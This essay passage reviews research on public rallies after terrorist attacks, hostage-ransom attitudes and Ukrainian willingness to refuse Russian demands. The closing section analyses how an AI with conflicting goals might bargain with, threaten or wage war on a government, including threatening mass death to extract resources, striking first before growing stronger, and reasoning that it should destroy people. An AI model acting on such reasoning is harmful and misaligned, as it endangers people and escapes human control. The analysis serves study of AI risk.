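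Richard Brody later extended the record to the Reagan years. Summits with the Soviet Union and developments in wars already under way lowered approval as often as they raised it. Sudden military interventions, major diplomatic moves and technological shocks such as the Sputnik launch produced rallies more reliably, in over three-quarters of 45 cases.

### Patriotism and the silence of opponents

One explanation is that people in a crisis support the president as a symbol of the nation. Brody preferred another, that approval rises because opposition politicians stop criticising the president. Journalists then have only supportive comments to report, and the public concludes that the president must be doing well.

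North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Cambodian forces captured the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, but only the second seizure produced a rally. Brody thought patriotism could not explain why people reacted differently to such similar events. Hetherington and Nelson reply that President Ford sent marines to rescue the *Mayaguez*, while President Johnson left the *Pueblo* in North Korean hands. Johnson's government got the crew back after 11 months by signing an apology that its negotiator had just disowned aloud. The two cases suggest, but can't establish, that people rally more to visible action than to patient bargaining.

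Hetherington and Nelson think political opponents usually go quiet because the public has already rallied. The day after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Republican presidential candidate John Connally criticised President Carter. The public reacted so badly that Connally reversed himself and called for "a solid front to Iran and the world". Democratic leaders in Congress had a similar experience when they criticised President Reagan over the invasion of Grenada. Hetherington and Nelson conclude that patriotism starts a rally and that the silence of opponents helps it last. Results also matter, since Carter's approval fell steeply as months passed without the hostages' release.

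### September 2001

The largest rally on record, and the standard example, followed al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 per cent on 10 September to 86 per cent on 15 September, then reached 90 per cent on 22 September, the highest for any president. The initial 35-point rise was nearly twice the previous record of 18 points, which his father set at the start of the 1991 Gulf War.

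| Approval of Bush among | August 2001 | 21 September 2001 | Early October 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Democrats | 28% | 84% | 45% |

Support among independents rose from 53 to 91 per cent in the same six weeks. Most of the new support therefore came from people who had neither voted for Bush nor felt loyal to his party. Democrats were also the first to withdraw their support.

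Trust in government rose as well, from 30 per cent in March 2001 to 64 per cent two weeks after the attacks, although the government had failed to prevent them. In January 2002 ABC News asked about trust in two ways. When the question mentioned the economy, health care and education, 38 per cent of people trusted the government most of the time or more, compared with 69 per cent when it mentioned national security and terrorism. Trust had risen because Americans were for a while judging the government mainly on national security and terrorism, not because they thought better of it in general. By July 2002 general trust had fallen almost to its old level.

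### The average attack

*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies covering more than 400,000 people in about 30 countries. Godefroidt converted each result into a correlation, which is zero when two things are unrelated and one when they move together perfectly. The average correlation between terrorism and rally attitudes, such as trust in leaders and attachment to the nation, was 0.09. A correlation of that size corresponds to about five points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards a political party.

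| Rally studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.155 |
| Israel | 0.004 |
| Other countries | 0.053 |
| About 11 September 2001 | 0.224 |
| About anything else | 0.061 |

In both Israel and the United States, terrorism was about twice as strongly linked to hostility towards outsiders as it was elsewhere, and the link was also stronger for Islamist attacks than for others. But on average, Israelis did not rally behind their leaders. Godefroidt suspects that much of the research on rallying describes how Americans felt about Bush.

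Even the small averages may be too high. Godefroidt found signs of publication bias in the rally studies, so researchers may have published positive results more readily than null ones. Nearly half of all the studies in her review questioned people only once, and many asked how worried or angry they were about terrorism. People who already trust the government may worry more because they take its warnings more seriously, so a link between worry and trust doesn't prove that an attack raised trust.

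### Comparing people interviewed before and after

Stronger evidence comes from surveys that were already under way when an attack occurred. Researchers compare people interviewed shortly before the attack with those interviewed shortly after. Nobody could have chosen an interview date with the attack in mind, so the two groups should be alike, and any difference in their answers should be due to the attack. The comparison fails if interviewers reach different kinds of people later in a survey, or if opinion was already changing.

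The second problem misled Mirya Holman, Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister, who studied the bombing of a concert in Manchester in May 2017. They found that people interviewed after the attack liked the prime minister, Theresa May, less than people interviewed before it, and argued that women leaders may lose support after attacks that would help a man. But May's popularity was falling throughout that month's election campaign. If a leader's approval falls by a tenth of a point every day for 30 days, it will average 1.5 points lower in the second half of the month than in the first, even if nothing happens. When Horiuchi and Johnson (2026) accounted for this decline in *Reassessing Gendered Reactions to Terrorist Attacks*, the apparent effect of the bombing disappeared. A separate Gallup survey from the same weeks showed neither a rise nor a fall.

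Horiuchi and Johnson then looked at ten attacks in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Tanzania, each with at least 14 deaths. Leaders' approval did not change measurably in the following week. People who live with repeated attacks may not see a new one as a reason to unite, and a theory about American presidents does not easily apply to the more authoritarian of these governments. However, Horiuchi and Johnson cite a study which found that trust in Nigeria's president rose after two Boko Haram attacks in December 2014, even as people identified less with the nation and more with their ethnic group.

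European results are also mixed. *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* (Nägel, Nivette and Czymara) describes a comparison of all eight deadly jihadist attacks that coincided with the European Social Survey, which also includes Israel and Russia. People rated their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10. Trust clearly rose after the January 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, fell after the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport, and barely changed after the 2016 truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market.

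On average, the eight attacks had no statistically significant effect on trust in any institution. Trust in parliament rose by an estimated 0.14 points or so on the ten-point scale, and eight cases are too few to rule out a real effect of that size. Peri, Rees and Smith (2022), in *Terrorism and Political Attitudes*, used the same surveys and found rallies, mostly in the region where an attack took place and across the country after especially prominent attacks. They measured trust in parliament and satisfaction with the government. Nägel and colleagues also came closest to finding a rally in trust in parliament, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

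Confrontations with other states seem to help leaders even less. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, examined 46 militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In the 27 countries they studied, leaders' approval fell on average. These disputes are closer to coercion than most terrorist attacks are, because some involve only a threat. But leaders chose some of the confrontations, and voters may have been punishing them for that.

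People in Western democracies do not seem to have grown used to terrorism since 2001. Researchers who extended Godefroidt's data to 2023 tested this with about 840 estimates of how Islamist attacks affected political attitudes in those countries. The reported effects shrank slightly each year, but the trend disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the studies. Before 2005, 63 per cent of the studies came from the United States, where effects are larger, compared with 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers also compared the London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019. Both made people feel more English or British and more favourable to strict security laws, by similar amounts. Only about a fifth of the 840 estimates concerned rallies, so this is better evidence about attitudes to security and immigration than about support for leaders.

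### Madrid, 2004

An attack can also help remove a government. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. The conservative government had sent troops to Iraq against the wishes of most Spaniards, but it led in the polls. Ministers blamed the Basque group ETA and kept doing so as evidence grew that the bombers were Islamists. Critics stayed silent for barely two days. By the eve of the election, protesters outside the ruling party's offices were demanding the truth, and the Socialists accused the government of lying.

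The opposition Socialists won Spain's general election three days after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), the economist José Montalvo compared the votes of people in Spain, who voted after the attack, with those of Spaniards abroad, who had already voted. He concluded that the bombings had changed the result.

The new prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, brought the troops home from Iraq within weeks of taking office. The bombers may have seen this as a concession, but Zapatero had promised the withdrawal before the attack, and many voters were angry that the previous government seemed to have misled them. The election result is therefore poor evidence that Spaniards wanted to give the bombers what they wanted in exchange for safety, and better evidence that a government can lose a rally in public support through its handling of an attack.

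### How long rallies last

The rallies after the Cuban missile crisis and the 1991 Gulf War had almost disappeared within six to eight months. George W. Bush's rally after the September 11 attacks lasted longer. His approval was still 68 per cent in November 2002, although he had lost more than half of the gain by then.

The rally behind Volodymyr Zelensky faded more slowly. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), trust in the Ukrainian president rose from 37 to 90 per cent after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 (reported by the analysis website Re: Russia, 2024). By December 2023 it had fallen to 77 per cent, losing a quarter of the gain, and by May 2024 to 59 per cent, losing nearly three-fifths. Gallup's *4 Charts Show Ukrainians' Shifting Views of Their Leadership* (2025) shows a similar pattern in his approval, which was 84 per cent in 2022, 81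 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2024.

Zelensky's support probably lasted mainly because the danger continued, as it does not after a single bombing, and because martial law prevented elections in which rivals could have campaigned against him. Part of the later decline in his support was not about him personally, since trust in the national government also fell by more than 15 points between 2023 and 2024 (Zapryanova and Vigers, 2024, *War Rally Fades for Ukraine's Leadership*).

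Zelensky saw smaller rallies in 2025. Trust in him rose after his public quarrel with President Trump in February and reached 74 per cent in early May, just after Ukraine signed a minerals agreement with the United States. It then slipped, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Level of people's trust in Zelenskyy decreases* (2025) reported. Later that year, a corruption scandal cut his rating by about ten points. He regained some of that support during peace negotiations, but the rally was weakening by the end of December, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026).

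KIIS was conducting a poll in October 2026 when the United States and Russia reached an agreement known as the "diesel deal" and Washington put more pressure on Ukraine. Trust in Zelensky was 43 per cent among people interviewed beforehand and 57 per cent among those interviewed afterwards (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Dynamics of trust in President V. Zelenskyy*). Only 274 people were in the first group, but sampling error would explain a gap of about nine points at most. KIIS has often found slightly lower trust in the first days of a survey, which may account for some of the rest. Grushetskyi, the institute's director, thinks the rise was mostly a rally, because those earlier differences were much smaller.

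### Supporting the leader and refusing the demand

People's trust in their president may not match their willingness to refuse an attacker's demand. In the October poll, 54 per cent of Ukrainians trusted Zelensky. Later that month, 76 per cent said Ukraine should keep fighting even if Russia tried to leave people without electricity, heat and sewage in winter (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*). Even if everyone who trusted Zelensky wanted to keep fighting, about a fifth of Ukrainians must have wanted to do so without trusting him, so their resolve did not depend on rallying behind him.

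Support for resistance was weaker in the east, at 58 per cent, with 24 per cent ready to comply with Russia's demands. It also depended on what people thought would follow a concession. Few Ukrainians would rely on Russia's word, so any assurance had to come from somebody else. *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports a poll that ended on 2 December 2026, in which 61 per cent flatly rejected handing over the rest of the Donbas region in return for Western security guarantees. The figure was 51 per cent if Western troops would arrive first with a duty to repel any new attack, and 75 per cent if Ukraine had to withdraw before receiving limited guarantees.

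### Do attacks make voters more willing to concede?

Godefroidt cites several studies in which terrorism increased support for military retaliation over diplomacy. The reaction seems to depend on whether people feel angry or afraid. Angry people tend to favour risky responses such as military action, while frightened people tend to prefer cautious ones, such as deporting immigrants or staying out of conflicts abroad. A threat that mainly frightens people might therefore produce less defiance than an attack that mainly angers them.

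The economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor tested willingness to concede more directly in *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010). They compared parts of Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Attacks made local people more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, especially in groups that usually supported the right. But beyond a certain level of violence, further attacks made people less accommodating.

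*Terrorism and Voting* (2014), by Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff, appears to show the opposite. Militants in Gaza began firing rockets into southern Israel in 2001 and gradually increased their range, so towns came under threat at different times for reasons unrelated to local politics. Right-wing parties' vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in places within range than in places outside it. The threat of a rocket was enough to change votes, even where few or none had landed.

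These findings are compatible because people can vote for the right without opposing concessions. Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased the right's share of the vote, but right-wing parties were becoming more willing to give up territory. In the 2003 election Ariel Sharon defeated a Labour leader who wanted to leave Gaza, and two years later Sharon withdrew Israel's settlers and soldiers from it. Frightened voters may choose a hard-liner because they trust him to protect them, including when he negotiates.

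Groups that use terrorism rarely achieve their political aims. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organisations. They had 42 policy aims between them and achieved three, or 7 per cent. All three successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military targets. Abrahms argues that when a group kills civilians, the survivors conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it says it wants. They see no point in meeting its demands because they don't expect that to stop the killing.

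The American list left out groups that had already won, such as the Algerian nationalists who used terrorism alongside guerrilla warfare to end French rule in 1962. Pape had found that hurting civilians by bombing rarely works, but he came to a different view of suicide terrorism. He counted 11 suicide campaigns that ended between 1980 and 2001 and linked six of them to significant policy changes by the target government. Much of the disagreement is about whether a partial withdrawal counts as success. Abrahms's figure also covers only the groups' political goals, so it leaves out the ransoms and prisoner releases that governments have often granted.

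### What a rally could do for a threatened government

A rally would mainly give a government time. While opponents hold back, leaders can refuse a demand without daily accusations of gambling with people's lives, and they can use the weeks to look for the weapon or prepare shelters. But they could not count on a rally, because most of the attacks researchers have studied since 2001 produced little or none. A leader who did get one and used the time badly could still lose public support, as Carter did.

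Leaders could also use their popularity to settle, as Kennedy did over Cuba in a deal he kept partly secret. Ukraine signed the minerals agreement openly, under American pressure, and trust in Zelensky peaked days later, but that deal was with an ally and on better terms than Washington had first proposed. People who rally to a leader for standing up to an enemy may desert him when he stops. Researchers who have surveyed the same Ukrainians repeatedly since 2021 judged in a PONARS Eurasia article that accepting Russia's territorial demand would strip Zelensky of public support.

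The public can't rally in response to a secret ultimatum, so a government that wanted public support would have to announce the threat and probably the demand as well. Refusing would then be easier, at least for a while, but the government could no longer concede quietly.

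## Do people still refuse when told how many may die?

In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians how many deaths they would accept to keep refusing Russia (*At any cost*, 2024), which surveys about trust in a president reveal little about. They repeated the survey with 2,580 people in December 2024 and January 2025 (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026). By then the war had killed about 80,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 12,000 civilians, and the front line was barely moving.

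Both surveys were conjoint experiments, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Researchers can infer from these choices how much weight people give to each feature, including features they might not want to discuss openly.

### One choice between two strategies

Respondents imagined that President Zelensky and his team were considering different strategies for the war. They saw four pairs of strategies on a tablet and chose one from each pair, without the interviewer's involvement. In the later survey, half of them answered the original questions, which looked three months ahead. The other half answered a harsher version that looked a year ahead. This is one pair that the harsher version could have produced:

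| Feature | Possible levels | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No concessions; recognise Crimea as Russian; recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian | No concessions | Recognise all three as Russian |
| Civilians killed | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| Soldiers and police killed | 40,000; 80,000; 160,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 5%; 10%; 45% | 45% | 5% |
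| Likely outcome | Full autonomy; negotiated neutrality; Russian-controlled government | Full autonomy | Russian-controlled government |

Russian troops would leave under both full autonomy and neutrality, but Ukraine could join the European Union or NATO only under full autonomy. The worst outcome was a ceasefire with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv. Someone who picked strategy A accepted 138,000 more deaths in a year than under strategy B, plus a much higher risk of nuclear attack.

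The original version had the same civilian death tolls, but military deaths ranged only from 6,000 to 24,000, and the nuclear risk was zero, 5 or 15 per cent.

Most pairs were less tidy than this one because a computer drew each level separately, so a strategy could combine heavy losses with a Russian-controlled government. It also means that a high nuclear risk appears about equally often alongside good and bad outcomes. If people choose high-risk strategies less often, the risk itself must be the reason.

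### What Ukrainians chose

A strategy's likely political outcome affected people's choices more than even the highest death tolls and nuclear risks did. In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy likely to result in a Russian-controlled government than one likely to result in full autonomy. In the later survey, the difference was about 31 points. Recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian made people 20 points less likely to choose a strategy in 2022 and 12 points less likely in the later survey.

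Tripling the highest nuclear risk, from 15 to 45 per cent, increased its effect by only about 4 percentage points. The much larger military death tolls in the harsher version had no more effect than the smaller ones in the original.

In 2022, when people could avoid a Russian-controlled government, they did so in 79 per cent of choices. In the later survey, the figure was 76 per cent in the original version and 77 per cent in the harsher one. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, where Dill works, describes the 2022 result as 79 per cent of people opposing every option that led to such a government. That may be slightly too strong, because the figure is an average over choices, and someone choosing at random would avoid such a government half the time. The result would also be 79 per cent if 58 per cent of people always avoided it and the rest chose at random.

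People were more divided over strategies that did not involve a Russian-controlled government. In 2022, 72 per cent chose to keep all of Ukraine's territory whatever the consequences, compared with 65 per cent in the later survey. Dill and colleagues attribute most of that decline to greater concern about military deaths and nuclear escalation.

### A refusal at any cost, or a very high price?

Dill and colleagues call this pattern categorical resistance, refusing an outcome whatever the consequences of refusal. They compare it with proportionality, the principle that the harm done by fighting should be in keeping with what the fighting achieves. Someone who thinks proportionally would tolerate more deaths for full independence than for a settlement that left Russia in charge. If people reasoned this way, high death tolls would count more heavily against strategies with worse outcomes, but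 the researchers found no significant difference.

People cared much more about deaths and nuclear risk when both strategies in a pair had the same territorial and political outcome. When the outcomes differed, neither deaths nor nuclear risk changed the chance of choosing a strategy by as much as 6 percentage points. People had clearly read the numbers, but they mostly used them to choose between strategies that had the same outcome.

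However, people who weighed the deaths but placed a very high value on avoiding Russian control would answer in much the same way. If about 30 million people live in government-held Ukraine, the 138,000 extra deaths under strategy A come to one for every 217 people. Someone weighing the harms would still choose A if living under a Russian-controlled government harmed each Ukrainian more than 1/217 as much as dying would. If a nuclear strike killed 100,000 people, 40 extra percentage points of risk would add 40,000 expected deaths and raise the threshold only to about 1/169.

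Many people who believe in trade-offs would accept those losses. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that Ukrainians would accept very heavy losses to avoid Russian rule, but they can't establish what the same people would do if refusing meant losing a third of the population.

Respondents also read that resistance would probably work. Strategy A ended with Russian troops leaving, so people who chose it were accepting losses in return for a likely victory. Czech leaders in 1939 and Danish leaders in 1940 had no such option, since they expected to lose their countries whether or not they fought.

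### Who was readier to concede

People more affected by the war were less opposed to territorial and political concessions, but they were no more sensitive than others to future deaths or nuclear risk. The difference in opposition came mainly from the eastern regions and those that Russia invaded first in 2022, and it remained when the researchers compared people with the same mother tongue. Ethnic Russians were also more willing to concede, while people who trusted the president or thought victory extremely important were more opposed.

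Suffering may not have made people in exposed regions readier to concede. Views in places with more shelling had not changed since 2022 any more than views elsewhere, so people in exposed regions may have had different opinions to begin with. The researchers also interviewed different people each time. If some residents had hardened while their neighbours softened, the average for the town could have stayed the same.

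### From nuclear threats to the Donbas

Simpler polls produced even more defiant answers early in the war. In November 2022, 95 per cent of Ukrainians said they would keep resisting if Russia went on bombing cities, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *89% of Ukrainians ready to fight back*. The figure was 91 per cent if Russia exploded a nuclear bomb over the Black Sea, and 89 per cent if it used tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield or against a city, only six points lower than for continued bombing.

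The reported questions included neither a number of deaths nor a Russian offer to compare with continued fighting. Ukraine was also winning back territory that month, and 93 per cent of respondents said a ceasefire required Russia to leave the whole country, including Crimea.

By 2026 many more Ukrainians were willing to accept some loss, but their answers depended heavily on what the loss was. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia* reported these KIIS poll results at the start of the year.

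| Concession | Against | Ready to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the front line without recognising occupied land as Russian | 50% | 39% |
| Officially recognise some territory as Russian | 58% | 25% |
| Hand over territory that Ukraine still controls | 66% | 18% |

When asked about territorial concessions in general, 53 per cent of respondents opposed them all and 33 per cent were ready to accept some, according to UNN's *More than half of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*.

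KIIS also asked repeatedly about handing over the rest of the Donbas (Ukraine's eastern Donetsk and Luhansk regions) in return for American and European security guarantees. In mid-January 54 per cent refused, and 52 per cent refused two weeks later, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees* (2026). A poll taken after mid-February found 62 per cent against, according to Censor.NET's *62% of Ukrainians oppose giving up Donbas in exchange for security guarantees*. Opposition was 57 per cent in April and 60 per cent in August, according to LB.ua's *KIIS* (2026). The mid-January poll had only 601 respondents, so some of this movement is probably due to chance.

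Many of those who refused to hand over the Donbas would still have accepted a different settlement. In a poll reported in the Kyiv Independent's *60% of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas to Russia*, 60 per cent of respondents opposed giving it up and 60 per cent would have accepted a freeze along the current front line with security guarantees, so at least 20 per cent must have given both answers.

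Distrust of Russia and of the Western guarantees mattered at least as much as principle in their refusal. In the mid-January poll, 35 per cent said Russia would not stop at the Donbas, 25 per cent did not believe in the Western guarantees, and 33 per cent said Ukraine cannot simply give away its land and people, according to NV's *54% of Ukrainians firmly oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees*.

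Ukrainians could also tire of the war without becoming more willing to give up the Donbas. In October 2026, 62 per cent said they would endure the war for as long as it took. Mukhina (2026), in *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, notes that this share had risen while Russia was bombing cities and Washington was easing sanctions on Moscow. By early December, with winter and power cuts setting in, it had fallen to 55 per cent. Grushetskyi reports that most of the drop came from people becoming unsure, and that the share who flatly refused to hand over the Donbas did not change.

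### How firmly do Americans support refusing kidnappers?

Mertes and colleagues asked 301 Americans how much they agreed that the government should "never concede to terrorist demands." The average answer was 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. Older and more conservative people agreed more strongly.

People's explanations suggest that much of this support was conditional. About a third said concessions would lead to more attacks, and fewer than one in ten mentioned saving the hostages. But 43 per cent said the government should decide case by case, which is hard to reconcile with "never." People who gave only reasons against concessions averaged 6.12 on the scale, while those who mentioned both sides averaged 4.14, barely above the midpoint.

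In a second study, 417 other Americans read a short description of hostage-taking and the no-concessions policy. About a quarter read nothing else. The rest also read a paragraph about research on the benefits of concessions, their costs, or both.

| Extra information | Support for never conceding | Expected release of hostages after a concession | Expected further attacks after a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
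| None | 5.50 | 3.17 | 6.05 |
| Concessions make a safe release more likely | 4.46 | 4.06 | 5.59 |
| Concessions encourage more kidnapping | 5.46 | 3.14 | 5.99 |
| Both | 4.80 | 3.87 | 5.72 |

*All answers are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.*

Reading one paragraph about the benefits of concessions reduced support for refusal by more than a point. A paragraph about the costs had almost no effect, probably because people already expected terrorists to spend a ransom on more attacks. They were much less sure that kidnappers would release anyone after being paid, and the paragraph on benefits in effect gave them some assurance. Those who read it found it less credible than the control group found the basic description, but it still changed their answers.

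The effect may not last outside a survey, since people answered minutes after reading the paragraph and heard no one argue against it. Those who read about both costs and benefits still leaned towards refusal. The participants were also young and fairly liberal on average, so Americans as a whole may support refusal somewhat more strongly.

### When the ransom would certainly work

In their third study, Mertes and colleagues described a single case to 829 Americans. Terrorists had kidnapped a journalist and wanted $1 million. A rescue was impossible because nobody knew where they were holding him. The kidnappers had a reputation for keeping their word, so he would go free if the government paid and die if it refused.

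The researchers then varied how the terrorists would probably spend the money (on their communities or on more attacks), what a poll showed most citizens believed in (saving lives whenever possible or rejecting terrorist demands), and what a petition urged the government to do (pay or not pay).

Average support for never conceding was 4.06, about a point lower than in the earlier studies. Support was somewhat higher if the ransom would pay for attacks (4.32) than if it would go to communities (3.79). The poll of other citizens did not change support for the general policy, but people considered paying in this case more appropriate when the poll showed that most citizens wanted to save lives.

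The petition came closer to measuring what people might do. The researchers' estimates imply that 37 per cent would sign a petition to pay even if the money would fund attacks and most citizens opposed concessions. That share rises to 55 per cent if the money would go to communities instead, and to about 65 per cent if most citizens also favoured saving lives. When the petition urged the government not to pay, the researchers counted everyone who declined to sign as supporting a concession. That overstates support for paying, because many people don't sign petitions.

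Some Americans may also support refusal partly because they think it is already the policy, whether or not they are right. In the first study, people who were more certain that the American government never concedes were also more likely to say that it never should. Mertes and colleagues treated any doubt that this was the policy as a gap in people's knowledge. But Gilbert reads the policy much more narrowly, and writes in the think tank CSIS's *Biden's Hostage Diplomacy, Explained* that most Americans are wrong to believe the United States has a general ban on concessions.

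### Which hostages people want to save

People are also more willing to help some hostages than others. *No Man Left Behind?* (Gilbert and Prather, 2024, preliminary draft) describes a 2020 survey of about 2,000 Americans. Respondents read about an American soldier, aid worker, journalist or hiker whom an armed group had captured abroad. Some captives had followed orders or travelled with official permission, while others had gone without telling anyone or had ignored orders or a warning.

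About 70 per cent of respondents supported a military rescue, but fewer than 30 per cent supported paying a ransom. Support for both fell when the captive had gone without permission, by about as much whether the captive had told nobody or had disobeyed. The captive's behaviour made little difference to support for a small rescue mission, but it mattered more when a rescue would put 1,000 soldiers at risk or when the kidnappers wanted a large ransom.

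This suggests people judge hostages more harshly as saving them becomes more expensive. A population that did nothing to provoke a threat would probably seem more deserving than a hiker who ignored a warning, though the study did not test this.

The popularity of rescue may also make support for refusal look firmer than it is. Refusing a ransom is easier for someone who imagines commandos will bring the hostage home. By Gilbert and Prather's count, missions led by American special forces recovered only six hostages alive between 2001 and 2023. Mertes and colleagues ruled out a rescue in their third study, which may partly explain why support for refusal was so much lower there.

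*Who supports hostage recovery?* (Gilbert and Prather, 2026) uses the 2020 survey and a January 2025 survey of 2,677 Americans to study how respondents differ. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to pay ransoms. In 2025 the researchers also varied whether President Biden or President-elect Trump had proposed the plan. Democrats were less supportive of every option when Trump proposed it, and Republicans were more supportive of every option except a prisoner exchange. The public's willingness to concede may therefore depend partly on which leader proposes the concession.

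Gilbert and Prather also cite research showing that people care more about a single, named victim than about a large, anonymous group. This could make a threat to thousands of strangers less moving than a video of one hostage. The tendency probably doesn't explain the Ukrainian results, though, because Ukrainians did respond to death tolls when both strategies had the same outcome.

### Why the demand matters

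Americans considering a ransom changed their minds easily, while most Ukrainians refused Russian rule even with well over 100,000 additional lives at stake. Comparing them directly proves little because the groups differed in many other ways. For example, the Americans were at peace and thinking about a stranger, while the Ukrainians were defending their own homes.

Comparing the different demands put to Ukrainians is fairer, because they faced the same enemy in every case. Their resistance depended strongly on what they would have to give up. They were most opposed to a Russian-controlled government, somewhat less opposed to giving up territory, and fairly evenly divided over freezing the front line. Israelis supported deals to free the hostages in Gaza by wide margins, although they were at war with the group that held them.

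Accepting an adversary's rule is an unusual concession because it removes the means of refusing later demands. A government that pays a ransom keeps its army, courts and police, and can still reject the next demand. Information about how often kidnappers release hostages can reassure someone who doubts that a ransom will work. It is harder to imagine what information would reassure Ukrainians about life under a government that Moscow controlled.

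People may also treat a limited demand as the first step towards being ruled. The Donbas is only part of Ukraine, but many of those who refused to give it up thought Russia would keep attacking afterwards. Security guarantees can partly reassure people that a limited demand won't lead to being ruled. In the KIIS poll that ended in December 2026, 19 per cent of respondents were willing to hand over the Donbas if limited guarantees followed a withdrawal, and 42 per cent were willing if Western troops were in place beforehand.

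Even then, about half flatly refused. Some of them may have doubted that the troops would fight. Others probably thought that Ukraine had no right to hand over its own citizens, whatever the guarantee.

### Imagined threats and real ones

No one died because of the answers to these surveys. Someone who chose a strategy with 160,000 military deaths did not have to send a son to the front and could change his mind without consequence. Gilbert and Prather note that people often respond differently to made-up characters than to real ones. Ukrainians at least knew what bombing was like, so their answers are probably better evidence than those of a public at peace.

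The Ukrainian surveys also left out many people who might have answered differently. Interviewers could not reach the occupied territories and did not question refugees abroad, some of whom may have preferred leaving to living with the dangers of continued resistance. The people who stayed had already made sacrifices for years, with an army in the field and foreign allies. A public facing a sudden ultimatum would have none of that experience and might not yet have decided that the demand was worth resisting.

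Social pressure probably made the answers more defiant, because telling an interviewer during a war that the country should give in can feel disloyal. The tablets and the mixed packages in the Dill experiments reduced this problem, because respondents could choose a strategy for its low death toll without saying they wanted to surrender. Direct questions about fighting on after a nuclear strike did not give respondents that option.

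Respondents also had no deadline. h.ua's *72% українців хочуть референдум щодо можливих територіальних поступок* (2026) reports that in a poll in late November 2026, half of Ukrainians put peace above any victory, while 40 per cent put victory first. Seventy-two per cent wanted a referendum on any territorial concession, and only 17 per cent would leave the decision to the president. A country can hold a referendum if it has months to decide, but Hácha had about three hours and the Danish government had less than two.

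## What changes when the threat comes from an AI?

An AI could have goals that conflict with people's and still have no reason to threaten them, because a fight might harm it too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies a standard theory of human wars to AIs that have such goals, are roughly as capable as people, and can anticipate their opponents' decisions. According to the theory, a war destroys things that both sides want, so they could nearly always divide those things in a way that both would prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from making a deal.

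### Why bargaining might fail

Suppose an AI and a government are competing for some resources. The AI has a chance p of winning a war, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. The AI can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and the government (1 − p)(1 − d). If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth, each can expect 40 per cent. The AI would then accept any share above 40 per cent, and the government would accept any deal that gave the AI less than 60 per cent.

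The AI and the government may still fail to agree if they have different ideas about who would win. Say the AI puts its chance of victory at 70 per cent, while the government puts the AI's chance at only 40. The AI then expects 56 per cent from a war and the government expects 48. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with an AI. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and researchers can't reliably read a system's plans from its inner workings. Some officials may also assume that a machine will always obey, and so see nothing to negotiate.

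A threat of mass death changes these calculations. If a war would destroy half of the resources, the same two sides would expect 35 and 30 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But a disease that kills people does no direct harm to software. Suppose the sides are evenly matched, and a war would not harm the AI but would destroy four-fifths of whatever the government kept. The AI would expect 50 per cent from fighting and the government only 10. The AI could then demand anything up to 90 per cent, and a government that considered only these expected shares would still do better to accept.

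A deal can also fail because one side expects the other to break it later. If the AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent now but will be 90 per cent next year, it will then be able to insist on at least 72 per cent of the resources. The government would get at most 28 per cent, compared with the 40 per cent it can expect from fighting now. Human leaders have started wars for this reason, and Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts in power with AI: companies keep making their systems larger, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI can help to improve AI. An AI that expected people to attack before it grew stronger might threaten them first.

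Once fighting starts, humans and an AI may find it hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at recognised lines, such as a coast or the ban on poison gas, because each expects the other to respect them. An AI may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in exchange for their own, and its data centres may be in human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

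### An AI that could do without people

Goldstein's theory stops applying when one side is vastly stronger, because that side has no need to bargain. *Extinction Attacks*, an online essay, describes how an AI in that position might reason that people would resist its goals, so it would be better off destroying them if it could. An AI that reasoned this way would gain nothing by issuing an ultimatum.

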